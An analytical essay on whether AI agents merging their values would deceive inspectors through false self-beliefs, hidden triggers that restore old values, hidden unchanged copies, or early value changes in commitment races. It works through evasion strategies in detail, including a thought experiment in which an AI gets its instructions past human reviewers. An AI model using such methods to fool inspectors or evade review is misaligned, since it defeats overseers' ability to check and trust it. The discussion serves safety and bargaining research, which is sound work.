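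Schwardmann and colleagues also asked the debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. This was the closest measure of what the debaters valued, and the evidence of a shift was weak. Having to argue for a position may change people's beliefs more easily than how they give money. An agent with a false self-belief would show a more extreme version of this pattern, since its beliefs about itself would change while its choices stayed the same.

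The longest study followed almost 1,000 Australian high-school boys for two years to compare three possible benefits of overconfidence. According to Scientific American, boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time, but overrating their intelligence didn't predict popularity. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or better performance. The researchers' suggestion that sport may matter more than cleverness to teenage boys is plausible, but they made it after seeing the result.

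### Whether lies are hard enough to tell

The theory depends on listeners being able to catch liars, but in laboratory tests people do this only slightly better than chance. If ordinary lies usually succeed, a liar gains little by believing them, and selection would hardly favour such a harmful habit.

Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most of these tests make detection unusually hard, because the liar tends to be a stranger with little at stake and the listener can't ask questions. Schwardmann and van der Weele add that outside the laboratory people try to deceive spouses, who have had years of practice, and recruiters and loan officers, who may have had training. In a third of their sessions, they gave employers a three-minute tutorial on spotting lies, to test whether private confidence mattered more to a trained audience. The results were too sensitive to a few unusual observations to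 answer that question.

More recent evidence suggests that people overestimate how well others can tell truth from lies. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, had people record true and false video messages about news events. The senders wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable than their false ones. When their task was to persuade, most told the truth even if they had a financial incentive to lie. Without that task, most followed the incentive. Fear of being disbelieved evidently affects what people do, but natural selection would respond to how often lies actually fail, so on balance this finding counts against Trivers.

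The objection is much weaker for AIs. An inspector that can read another agent's internal state may be far better at catching lies than any human listener, so an agent facing inspection would have more reason to believe its own false account.

Other researchers accept that people deceive themselves but doubt that they do it to deceive others. Egan (2011) argues that self-deception may have evolved because it benefits the individual directly. People might overrate themselves because it feels good, or because optimism makes them try harder. The usual reply is that feeling good doesn't by itself help anyone survive or reproduce, and that natural selection could have made people more motivated without distorting their beliefs.

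In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker gives the second half of this reply in more detail. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth attempting, but a person acts only when the chance seems to be above 50%. The person could come to believe that the chance is 70%, but Pinker points out that it would be better to keep the accurate estimate and lower the threshold to 30%. The false estimate might also mislead the person in other decisions. Pinker makes an exception for deceiving others. A listener looking for signs of what the speaker knows responds to the belief itself, so changing the belief can help deceive the listener in a way that changing the decision rule can't.

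### Bias without a hidden truth

Pinker thinks psychologists apply the theory too freely. Self-deception in the strict sense requires a mind to hold both an accurate and an inaccurate picture of the same thing, and the part with the accurate picture must control what the other part learns. An inaccurate thermostat doesn't deceive itself. In an experiment that von Hippel and Trivers cite, people had inflated images of their own looks. Pinker asks whether any evidence shows that their brains also held a more accurate image.

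The experiments on persuasion raise the same question. In *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*, Zhang and Rand (2025) reject the inference from one to the other. The debaters could have persuaded themselves without hiding anything from themselves. They put more effort into finding arguments for their own side, and Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that they then failed to allow for how one-sided their search had been. This would bias their beliefs even if no part of their minds kept a more accurate estimate.

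There is therefore fairly good evidence that expecting to persuade others biases people's beliefs, and that confidence persuades, though the effects are modest. There is much weaker evidence that people still hold the truth somewhere in their minds while they do this. The second claim is the important one for an inspector, who might be able to find the truth if the mind has kept it.

### Whether a designed mind would deceive itself

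Harnad (2011) asks why unconscious robots would "bother to misinform themselves so as to misinform others more effectively". Harnad argues that if humans were only machines for surviving and reproducing, there would be no problem of self-deception to explain. A robot has no guilty expression to suppress, and it could presumably state a falsehood in the same way as a truth.

A robot would have a reason to deceive itself, however, if someone could read its beliefs. If agent A compares agent B's statements with B's beliefs, then B, which wants only thumbtacks, can't safely lie to A, but it can change its beliefs to match its statements. This is true whether or not B is conscious.

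The other benefits that von Hippel and Trivers describe apply less well to AI agents. An AI with spare computing power could probably handle the extra work of lying, although that work might attract an inspector's attention. Lighter punishment for an innocent mistake also matters less before a merge. Once A knows that B's account is false, A needs a correct one before it can agree to a mix of goals, even if B believed the false one.

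B's false belief might interfere with its own planning too. Pinker imagines someone who always dresses too warmly and therefore resets a thermometer to read five degrees too high. This fixes the clothing problem, but the person may then leave potted plants outside on a freezing night. Similarly, if B consults the false record of its values when it predicts its own behaviour or leaves instructions for a successor, it may work against thumbtacks by mistake. B would have to separate the record it uses to answer questions from whatever it uses to plan, and an inspector could notice that separation too.

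Natural selection favours self-deception if it helps a person's genes spread, even if the person ends up worse off. In a merge, the self-deception is meant to benefit B's original values instead. It also has to be deliberate, whereas natural selection works over many generations without anyone deciding to hide the truth. B must choose a false account, put it in place before the inspection and then forget having done so. But it can also choose a far bigger falsehood than people seem able to manage. The participants in Schwardmann and van der Weele's first experiment shifted their estimates by about four percentage points, while B could replace its whole account of what it wants.

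B gains from self-deception only if its original values still influence something after the inspection. In the earlier example, A accepts B with probability 0.9 if B appears to give paperclips half the weight, and the merged agent then has 50 units of resources to spend on B's share. Suppose the two agents write down their utility functions and build a new agent from them. B supplies the false function, believing it to be true, and the new agent spends 25 of those units on paperclips. B can expect 22.5 units for thumbtacks, the same as if it had sincerely changed its values. If the merged agent instead keeps both old networks and adds up their scores, B's real ranking carries over unchanged, all 50 units go to thumbtacks, and B can expect 45.

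If the merged agent is built from written functions, a false self-belief still has one advantage over a sincere change, because B keeps its old goal if A turns it down. With r units of its own to fall back on, B can expect 22.5 + 0.1r units for thumbtacks if it only believes its values have changed, and 22.5 + 0.05r if they really have.

A false belief about itself can also help B in bargaining, because B could sincerely believe the kind of false claim that Armstrong's liar uses to get a better deal.

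### Where the truth remains

The participants who stopped watching the videos about Mark could avoid the truth entirely, because it was in videos they hadn't seen. B can't avoid the truth about its own values this way. If B's planner still ranks futures by thumbtacks, that ranking is inside B, whatever B believes. If B deleted the ranking, it would sincerely change its operating values instead of merely being wrong about them. So an agent with a false belief about its own values always still contains the truth about them, even though many human biases may not require the truth to be anywhere in the person's mind.

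An inspector can therefore look for the original values in the planner, though the ranking may be spread through a huge network in a form nobody can interpret. The inspector can also offer B real choices between the two goods, but this test works only if B's planner takes the offers at face value. B will pass only if the planner works out that choosing paperclips now will lead to more thumbtacks later. But then B contains a plan to mislead A, which is the kind of thing a false self-belief was supposed to make unnecessary. So false self-belief works best against an inspector that can detect lies but can't read the planner or test it well.

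Even an inspector who could read every plan might not be safe. In a thought experiment from the AI alignment literature, developers have trained an AI to shut down any thought that leads towards deceiving them. The AI sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory run by people, and it notices that very long instructions cause long delays. The delays occur because human operators review the instructions. The AI can't consider how to avoid the review, because its training blocks that thought, but it can still treat a delay as an obstacle and try to get round it.

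When its reasoning about the delays keeps stopping, another part of the AI tries a method that has worked on other problems. It restates the situation as an abstract network, as it does for strategy games and data routing, and searches for a solution there. The solution is to send a dozen or so small requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday, which gets the instructions past the operators. The block never triggers because the developers trained it on thoughts about people, and the AI has been thinking about points and connections.

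Each step in this process is useful and harmless elsewhere, so the developers couldn't remove them all without making the AI much less capable. The steps combine to mislead the operators because avoiding review serves the AI's goal, and a capable AI is good at finding whatever serves its goal. An inspector who searched the AI beforehand would find neither an intention to deceive nor the second, accurate account of its intentions that Pinker requires. The inspector would need to know the goal and predict how the AI would use its general skills to pursue it in a situation that had not yet come up.

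The story is invented and deliberately specific. Some readers think its conclusion is too pessimistic, because an AI might check every plan for deception from several angles, including plans it had restated in another form. It might also want to be honest, and use its intelligence to notice and avoid accidental deception as it solves other problems. Both suggestions are reasonable for developers who can shape an AI's motives during training. They are less useful to A, which meets B after B's values have formed and can't influence whether B wants to be honest.

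The second part of the thought experiment suggests that an agent's self-deception may not last. The AI translates its solution back into ordinary terms and discovers that it had all the necessary knowledge from the start. It then investigates why it couldn't think the thought directly. B could likewise discover a love of thumbtacks that it had hidden from itself. It would keep seeing itself choose thumbtacks, and the better it was at explaining surprising patterns, the sooner it would be likely to work out why. If that happened before or during the inspection, B would have to confess, lie or hide the truth from itself again.

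A different approach is to set up the merger so that an AI gains nothing by deceiving the other side. The AI could then think freely about deception and still decide against it. Armstrong's rule, which lets a randomly chosen party decide everything, comes closest to this, but it gives up most of the gains from trade, which were the reason to merge.

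## A hidden trigger that restores the original values

If B sincerely changes its values, an inspector will find none of the original ones in B's planner, but half of B's share will then go to paperclips permanently. By its original values, B would do best to care about paperclips while A inspects it and go back to wanting only thumbtacks after the merge.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) made a similar point about promises in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. David Gauthier had argued that it is in our interest to be truly trustworthy, because others shut untrustworthy people out of beneficial agreements and most of us can't hide our intentions well enough to fake trustworthiness. Parfit replied that this shows, at most, that being trustworthy benefits us while we are negotiating. If we could later break a promise secretly and quickly, it would be better for us to stop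 being trustworthy "just long enough to break our promise". People can rarely drop a character trait at a chosen moment, but an AI that can rewrite itself might be able to.

Parfit also describes a robber who threatens to kill a parent's children unless the parent opens the safe. The parent takes a drug that causes a short period of madness. The robber sees that threats no longer work and leaves. The madness is useful only while the robber is there and does harm as long as it lasts, so the parent wants it to wear off soon. This plan works even if the robber knows the madness is temporary, but in a merge B has to hide from A that its change is temporary, because A is giving up its independence in return for what the merged agent will do later.

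### Setting the trigger and forgetting it

Miller and colleagues call this a "switch-back mechanism". An AI first hides something like a computer virus near its code that will restore its current utility function after a while. It then really changes the function and erases its memory of hiding the virus. When the inspector arrives, the AI has the new values, acts on them and believes that it will keep them. Miller and colleagues stress that the return must be involuntary, because by then the AI no longer wants its old values back.

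Because the AI forgets, it can be both deceiver and deceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a human version that takes place over time. An official who has broken the law destroys the records and writes false diary entries, knowing that she will probably forget doing so. When investigators question her a year later, she has forgotten, and after consulting the diary she sincerely believes that she is innocent, so she never has to believe both stories at once.

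The official relies on her memory fading, but B would have to delete its memory of the trigger on purpose. B would also need some innocent memory of the time it spent setting the trigger. It could keep its other memories. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, an atheist sets out to believe in God because that seems the best bet. The atheist succeeds, still remembers the plan, and concludes that God's grace was at work even in this misguided start. B could likewise remember that it adopted A's goal to win A over, and be glad that it did.

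B also has to keep the thumbtack ranking, or enough information to rebuild it, somewhere, because its plan is to restore its old values. An inspector who knows where to look could find that information. The official can destroy every record of the truth because her plan doesn't require recovering it.

### Where the trigger could be

The simplest place to hide a trigger is inside the agent. *Proof of Collusion*, a post about how cryptography could help AIs cooperate, suggests that an AI rewriting itself to become easier to inspect would have a good opportunity to add triggers that nobody has the computing power to find. Theorems about some kinds of machine-learning models support the idea. But a trigger inside B also has to survive the merge. If the two agents write down their utility functions, build a new agent from them and shut down, a trigger in B's old code stops running too.

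A trigger in B's surroundings avoids this problem and is outside what A is inspecting. Leskelä mentions agents that keep quiet about "processes they set in motion earlier" that are now separate from them. Such an agent knows what it is leaving out, so an inspector who can detect concealment might notice the omission. B has forgotten its trigger, so neither B nor A knows the relevant fact about a relay station somewhere. B even passes Leskelä's test for the ability to commit, because the picture it gives A matches its own self-model.

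A could demand to know everything relevant about B's surroundings, but Leskelä thinks this would be impossibly strict, because tiny differences in what two agents know can matter. However, the trigger might not work, because it has to reach the merged agent and change it, and that agent may be careful about which inputs it accepts.

B could also rely on an ally to alter the merged agent later. Unlike a simple mechanism, an ally can wait for a good moment and change the plan if the merge doesn't go as B expected. But the ally has its own goals, so it might sell the secret to A, or decide afterwards that it prefers the merged agent as it is.

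The most reliable ally would be a copy of B that never changed. A comment by Nisan Stiennon in *Proof of Collusion* describes an AI that writes a cooperative program, presents it as its own source code, and defects once the other side has cooperated. Any proofs about the program are correct, but they concern the wrong agent. The AI itself never changes. In a merge, B could let A inspect a copy whose values have sincerely changed, while the original stays hidden and waits to interfere.

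### The changed agent's reasons to look for the trigger

The main weakness of the plan is that B, once changed, doesn't want it to succeed. Everitt and colleagues formalised the reasoning by which an agent protects its current goals, and the changed B applies it to the values it adopted to pass inspection. It judges a return to its old values by these new ones, and finds it a bad idea.

How bad depends on the new utility function. Suppose that it is the average of two square roots, one of the number of units spent on paperclips and one of the number spent on thumbtacks. B's share is 50 units, and an even split gives

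½√25 + ½√25 = 5

If the trigger works, all 50 units go to thumbtacks, and the same function gives ½√50, or about 3.54. Splitting only 25 units evenly would give the same value. So the changed B would give up as many as 25 units, half of its share, to prevent a reversion it knew was coming. If it thought there was a 10% chance of a trigger, it would give up at most about 2.9 units to remove the risk.

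Miller and colleagues tell a story about an AI that starts out wanting only paperclips and changes its utility function so that its programmers won't switch it off. It had considered just pretending to change, but the chance of being caught was too high. Much later, when it has superhuman intelligence and really does care about people, it realises that its earlier self might have left a mechanism to switch its values back. It remembers having been too stupid at the time to build one, but its earlier self could have planted that memory. It uses a lot of computing power to search for the mechanism, and even considers destroying itself in case it turns back into a paperclip maximiser, but decides that the risk is too small to justify that.

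Miller and colleagues conclude that many kinds of AI would take precautions against their own past selves. This makes B's plan harder, because the trigger must escape both an outside inspector and B's later self, which has full access to B's code and memory. The later self also knows how B thinks and can consider where B would have hidden a trigger.

The original B also has advantages, because it moves first. It can rehearse the search its later self is likely to make and hide the trigger where that search would miss it. It can leave false memories that point the wrong way. It could even alter how its later self searches, for example by making certain possibilities seem not worth checking. But each of these measures changes B's mind further, and an outside inspector with different habits of thought might notice an oddity that B had learned to ignore.

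The trigger becomes easier to find after the merge, because the merged agent has the resources and knowledge of both sides, while only one side built the trigger. The merged agent also has both A's reasons and the changed B's reasons to look for it. If the trigger fired early, the merged agent would have less time to search, but if it fires while A can still withdraw, B loses the merge.

Before the merge, the changed B wants any trigger gone, so it has some reason to help A's inspectors, who may have tools that it lacks. Researchers have begun to explore this kind of help with present models. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests whether a language model can name a trigger planted in it. But B also still wants the merge. With the square-root function above, even a merge that ends in reversion is worth 3.54 to B, while rejection may be worth nothing. If B finds a trigger by itself, it may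 prefer to remove it without telling A. A also can't count on B to report every suspicion, since A might then reject the merge.

A well-known science-fiction film shows how relying on an ally to restore the original values can fail. A secret agent lets his side replace his memories with those of an ordinary man so that he can infiltrate a group of psychic rebels. The rebels' leader reads his mind but doesn't discover the plan. When the agent's old friend tries to restore the original personality, however, the new man refuses, escapes and defeats the friend.

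### A clause that protects the original values

An agent could also protect its original values more openly, with a veto on later changes. Miller and colleagues describe this veto as a clause in the new utility function, U₂, that sets an enormous penalty on any later change that would be worse by the old one, U₁. Such a clause would have kept the former paperclip maximiser from turning against paperclips. If an AI adds one every time it changes its utility function, each new change has to be an improvement by every utility function it has ever had.

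Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates the drift that the clause is meant to stop with a human example. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, since he will still be very peaceful and can give the money to charity. He might be willing to take five such pills, but the Gandhi who decides about the sixth cares a little less about staying peaceful. If each new version of him accepts five more, he ends up as a murderer. To prevent this, the essay suggests, the original Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took more than five pills.

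The new Gandhi would be tempted to set his own limit five pills later. Miller and colleagues consider a similar difficulty. The AI that wrote the clause might also restrict its later self's desire to add limits, because those limits would serve U₂ and could interfere with U₁.

The clause makes the AI a less attractive partner. It penalises changes that are worse by U₁, and returning to U₁ will often not be worse by that measure. So the clause discourages the AI from moving further from its old goal but may not discourage it from going back. Miller and colleagues give the example of a thumbtack maximiser dealing with a former paperclip maximiser. The thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust the other AI's new goal of making thumbtacks if the next change could easily erase it.

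Unlike a trigger, the clause restores the original values only if the AI decides to change, and the AI will judge that change by all of U₂, including its new concern for its partner's goal. The clause is also part of the AI's operating values, so an accurate inspection will reveal it. B could therefore expect A to object to the clause or offer less, which gives B a reason to leave it out and rely on a trigger that A can't see.

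### When a trigger beats a sincere change

In the earlier example, B can expect 15 units for thumbtacks if it keeps its values, and 22.5 if it sincerely gives paperclips half the weight. Suppose now that B sets a trigger, that A finds it before the merge with probability d, and that B then gets nothing. If A doesn't find it, A accepts B with probability 0.9 and all 50 units eventually go to thumbtacks. B can expect

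0.9 × 50 × (1 − d) = 45(1 − d)

which is more than 22.5 only if d is below 0.5. By these invented numbers, an inspection that finds half of all triggers is enough to make B indifferent between hiding one and changing sincerely.

The merged agent may also find the trigger later. If it only removes the trigger and keeps to the agreed mix, 25 units still go to thumbtacks, just as they would after a sincere change. B loses nothing compared with that option, but it gains nothing either, and it has still taken the risk that A would find the trigger first. If s is the probability that the merged agent removes the trigger in time, B can expect 45(1 − d)(1 − s/2), and the trigger pays only if

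d < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

| Chance that the merged agent removes the trigger (s) | The trigger pays if A's chance of finding it (d) is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 |

A merged agent that is good at searching therefore makes even a mediocre inspection beforehand more of a deterrent.

A trigger can also tempt agents that would never change sincerely. Without one, B had 20 units of its own to fall back on and did best to keep its values, which gave it 29 units for thumbtacks against 23.5 for a sincere change. If A never finds the trigger, B can expect 45 units from the merge, plus 2 from the one case in ten in which A turns it down and the trigger restores its old values. If A does find the trigger, and B removes it and keeps its new values, 10 of B's 20 units go to thumbtacks. Ignoring later searches, B can expect 47 − 37d, where d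 is the chance that A finds the trigger, and this is more than 29 if d is below about 0.49. A was going to treat B's good alternatives as a sign that B had no need to alter itself, but they are a much weaker sign if triggers are hard to find.

These problems also affect agents that sincerely changed their values. Such an agent can't be sure that it has no trigger, so it may use resources on a search that finds nothing. If B uses the 2.9 units that it would give up to remove a 10% risk, its expected units for thumbtacks fall from 22.5 to about 21.2. The original B should account for this loss before it changes.

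Its partners will be suspicious too, as Miller and colleagues point out, and this makes a change of values less useful. Suppose A is so worried about triggers that it accepts a changed B with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9. A sincere change then gives B 0.55 × 25 = 13.75 units for thumbtacks, less than the 15 it gets by staying as it is. A trigger gives it 27.5(1 − d), which is still more than 15 if d is below about 0.45. Suspicion alone can therefore deter agents that would have changed sincerely but not those with triggers, which would give A good reason to become more suspicious.

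Miller and colleagues expect AIs to respond by looking for hard-to-fake evidence of a change, and by adopting utility functions that others can easily verify. That would help an honest B show what it values now, but wouldn't help it show that it had left no trigger in its surroundings.

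## Changing values early: the reasoning of commitment races

In the examples so far, B chose its front to please a particular partner and had to hide or erase its reasons. B could instead change its values long before it knows that A exists. A would then find no plan to deceive it, because B never had one. According to an argument about "commitment races", agents may gain by making such changes as early as possible.

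### How a commitment race works

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that being able to bind oneself is an advantage in a conflict, and *Cooperative AI* applies the point to AI systems whose code others can inspect. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. One driver can win by visibly giving up the ability to turn, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other can then only swerve or crash, and so swerves.

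The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that advanced AIs might race to do the equivalent. His argument is about consequentialists, meaning agents that choose actions only by their expected results. He calls them cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever they expect resisting to be worse, even if the other side created the threat on purpose. He also calls them bullies because they make threats whenever they expect others to give in.

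Suppose A and B are consequentialists that will later have to divide something. If B commits to a demand and A learns of it, A will take the demand as given and choose its best response. B can foresee this, so it gains by committing to a high demand first. A can reason the same way. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done, because it would adapt to whatever it learned.

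One agent's commitment can come first in the race even if it isn't earlier in time. If A works out by reasoning alone that B must have committed to a high demand, A will give in just as if it had seen the commitment. Thinking about the other side is therefore risky, so agents have a reason to commit while they still know very little. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

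Commitments made in ignorance can be incompatible. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about bargaining and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could hope for. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

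The difference between them could be small. In the earlier division of 100 units, where A's utility is √x and B's is the number of units it gets, the Nash solution gives A 33.3 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires

√x/10 = (100 − x)/100

which gives A 38.2. The two AIs would be fighting over fewer than five units.

### A change of values as a commitment

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) and the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on preventing conflict between AIs both count a change of values as a kind of commitment. Before they bargain, agents in DiGiovanni's model can bind themselves, open or close the channels through which they learn about each other, or think and develop new abilities. They can bind themselves in stages or indirectly, for example by leaving later decisions to a successor with a different goal.

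An agent that has really changed its values doesn't need to promise anything, because it now wants to do what it would have promised. An inspection lets others see the change. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that aggressive commitments may become more attractive when agents can verify how others make decisions.

A driver in a game of chicken can protect themselves by wearing a blindfold, since the other driver gains nothing by throwing away a steering wheel unseen. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can similarly block information about the other agent until it has made its own commitment. But A can't merge safely without inspecting B, so it has to look eventually. It can only make its own commitment before it looks, which means joining the race.

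Miller and colleagues give a simple example of values that work as a commitment. Two agents must agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. One has values that make any share below $80 unbearable. Armstrong's liar only claimed to need $80, but this agent does need it. A partner that just wants as many dollars as possible will accept $20 rather than get nothing. If both agents find any share below $80 unbearable, no split satisfies them and both get nothing.

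Suppose two flexible agents would split the money equally, and that an agent must decide whether to change before it knows what its partner has done. If q is the probability that the partner has changed, the agent can expect, in dollars,

80(1 − q) if it changes and 50(1 − q) + 20q if it stays flexible

so changing pays if q is below 0.6. If exactly six in ten agents had changed, every agent could expect $32 either way and none would have a reason to switch. But 36% of meetings would then be between two changed agents and would produce nothing.

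Agents could do even worse if they misjudge each other. If both think q is 0.3, each expects $56 from changing and $41 from staying flexible, so both change and both get nothing. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* gives reasons to expect such mistakes even from advanced AIs. Each AI has an incentive not to find out what the other will do before it commits. The other's past behaviour is a poor guide, because it probably had less at stake then and has since revised its own beliefs about others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also notes that there may be several incompatible rational ways to play a game.

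### What an early change hides, and what it costs

If B changes its values to suit A, its memories or code history may reveal the plan, but if it changed years earlier, there is no such plan to find. B may have had only a general reason to change, such as noticing that agents that can't bear small shares tend to get large ones, or no reason at all. Training could favour AIs that hate giving in, just as natural selection may have favoured humans who get angry when someone cheats them, without anyone deciding to bargain harder. Even if A discovers that B once had different values, it may not be able to tell a strategic change from ordinary development.

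The disadvantage of changing early is that B can't choose values to please a partner it doesn't know yet. In the earlier example, B gained by caring about paperclips because A wanted paperclips. If B had changed before it knew this, it might have come to care about staples. An early change has to be useful with many possible partners, so B might come to find small shares intolerable, hate threats or like keeping agreements. B also has to live with the new values for longer, and may lose other deals because of them. Changing early is therefore better suited to an agent that wants to bargain hard than to one that needs to win over a wary partner.

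Agents can also have harmless reasons for changing their values early. One is to adopt what the Center's agenda calls a surrogate goal. An agent designs its successor to care about something new slightly more than about the original goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the new thing. Carrying out the threat then doesn't harm the original goal. This resembles the hatred of green paperclips in Miller and colleagues' story, except that the successor is supposed to concede exactly as much as it would have anyway. The agenda suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. It also warns developers that a strict ban on AIs changing their own values could rule out this safeguard.

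Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes another reason to act early, since some deals depend on both sides being uncertain about the future. Two AIs that don't know which of them will become stronger might both agree to equal weights now, but the stronger one would refuse once it knew. An early change of values could be one side's part of such a deal, so A would be wrong to treat every early change as a trick.

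### Refusing to reward strategic values

A could try to remove the incentive by refusing to let any agent profit from values it adopted to influence others. In the $100 game, A would offer $50 to a partner that had made itself need $80, and would accept getting nothing when the partner refused. An agent that expected this would have no reason to change its values.

A doesn't have to refuse every time. If it gives in with probability 0.62, the changed agent can expect 0.62 × $80 = $49.60, slightly less than it would have got by staying flexible. A can expect $12.40, which is less than the $20 it would get by always giving in but better than nothing.

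Refusing to give in to threats is dangerous if the other side makes a mistake. Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb and always carries out threats. The other escapes from slavery by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. Then the bomb's owner briefly forgets this and demands a coconut. The other person refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

A also has to decide which partners to refuse. Miller and colleagues find it hard even to define blackmail. An agent that insists on $80 looks like a blackmailer, but one that asks for $50 doesn't, and neither does a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. When a demand comes from an agent's values, refusal can deter only agents that chose their values with partners in mind. If B has always found small shares unbearable, A loses $20 by refusing and deters nobody. A would need to know B's history, perhaps from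 a provenance record, to tell which kind of agent B is.

A reader's comment on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post, suggests that A may not need individual histories. The discussion calls an agent a "rock" if it has a fixed demand and nobody can negotiate with it. Refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If most rocks are former schemers that have concealed their origins, other agents will learn to suspect all rocks and refuse their demands, and the trick will stop working.

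This seems right if schemers are common, but agents that developed stubborn values innocently would suffer too. If schemers are rare, A would give up a lot of $20 shares to deter very few schemers. A's policy is also itself a commitment. Another agent could commit to punishing anyone that refuses its demands, and the two commitments would conflict.

### Making the change conditional

B might avoid collisions by adopting values that depend on its partner's values. It would need $80 from a flexible partner, be content with half if the partner had the same conditional values, and accept $20 from a partner that needed $80 whatever happened. The table shows how many dollars each kind of agent receives.

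| | Flexible partner | Conditional partner | Unbending partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible agent | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Conditional agent | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Unbending agent | 80 | 80 | 0 |

A conditional agent never does worse than a flexible one, so every flexible agent should become conditional. Once they all have, a conditional agent gets $50 with another conditional agent and $20 with an unbending one, the same as flexible agents got before. An agent again gains by becoming unbending if fewer than six in ten partners have done so. The race to commit therefore continues among conditional agents, despite the exception.

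The Center's agenda reaches a similar conclusion about two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing the other's. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two were incompatible, but it might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more. DiGiovanni considers an agent that waits to read the other's program before choosing its own. The other can write its program to demand more from anyone who reads it first, so the agent may prefer to choose without looking. DiGiovanni thinks none of these methods guarantees compatible demands, but doesn't think conflict is inevitable.

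Agents could instead keep their demands and change what happens when those demands clash. For instance, they might agree to honour the result of a simulated war rather than fight a real one. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes them all better off whatever strategies they started with. Macé and colleagues report that sufficiently transparent agents each have an incentive to adopt strategies that guarantee every agent an outcome at least as good as its least preferred trade. The proof assumes that agents hold certain beliefs and can check how others would have responded to different commitments.

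In the $100 game, two agents that had only committed to demanding $80 could then be sure of at least $20 each. But that guarantee is worth little to two agents whose changed values make anything below $80 unbearable, even though their original selves would have been glad of the $20. Collisions between changed values may therefore be harder to repair than collisions between demands.

### Agents that don't need to commit early

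Updateless decision theory is meant to give agents the benefits of early commitment without having to rush to commit. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the facts of its situation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying only loses you money. But before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying was ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays.

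An ordinary consequentialist settles for $20 when it meets an agent that can't bear less than $80. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to choose before it met anyone. If a policy of refusal would have deterred enough agents from changing their values, it refuses the $20, even though it never bound itself to do so.

Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), argues that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because the best policy depends on what the agent believed at the start. An agent that expected most stubborn partners to be naturally stubborn would give in to them. If it expected most to be schemers, it would refuse, and if it expected most partners to be timid, it would make aggressive demands. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs can therefore end up in conflict even if each follows its theory perfectly.

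In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never need to avoid information, since it can learn something and still act as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the agent must still decide in advance how much its actions should depend on what it learns. An agent whose actions depend heavily on what it learns can respond well to others, but others can also exploit it.

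Another commenter illustrated the problem using HawkBot, which always goes straight in the game of chicken. If you would swerve for HawkBot, your opponents will turn themselves into HawkBots, but if you wouldn't, you are a HawkBot yourself and will crash into the next one you meet.

Yudkowsky and others expect superintelligent agents to find a way to avoid commitment races. Soto doubts that greater intelligence will be enough. As an AI becomes more capable, it can beat a human at Go more easily, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, since smarter agents find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more than their share.

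One reader of Soto's post suggested that agents compromise by taking full account of anything they work out by thinking, while remaining updateless about what they observe. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that this works well if everyone does it, but some agents may still see an advantage in exploiting those that do.

### Taking time before committing

The April 2025 post argues that agents don't have to hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes before committing, provided that it doesn't yet simulate the other side. Both agents would then choose moderate demands, and a rule for punishing excessive demands would limit the losses from small mistakes.

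In the post's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. More generally, if both demand d% of the pie, and d is more than 50, each ends up with

200 − 3d

per cent. Two demands of 60% leave each side with 20%, and two demands of two thirds leave nothing. The rule copes with small disagreements, but it wouldn't save two agents that both insisted on 80%.

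Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to any rock that became a rock before it could have known about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because the exception can't have encouraged a rock that didn't know about it. But if agents make this exception, those that commit in ignorance win again.

An agent B that changed its values before it knew anything about A is such a rock. A's policy can't have influenced the change, so A may as well give in. If B had planned the change with A in mind, A would have had a reason to refuse. The only answer in the discussion is that even simple agents might foresee, in a general way, that others will refuse to give in to rocks. The author finds this plausible but is no longer sure that commitment races end fairly.

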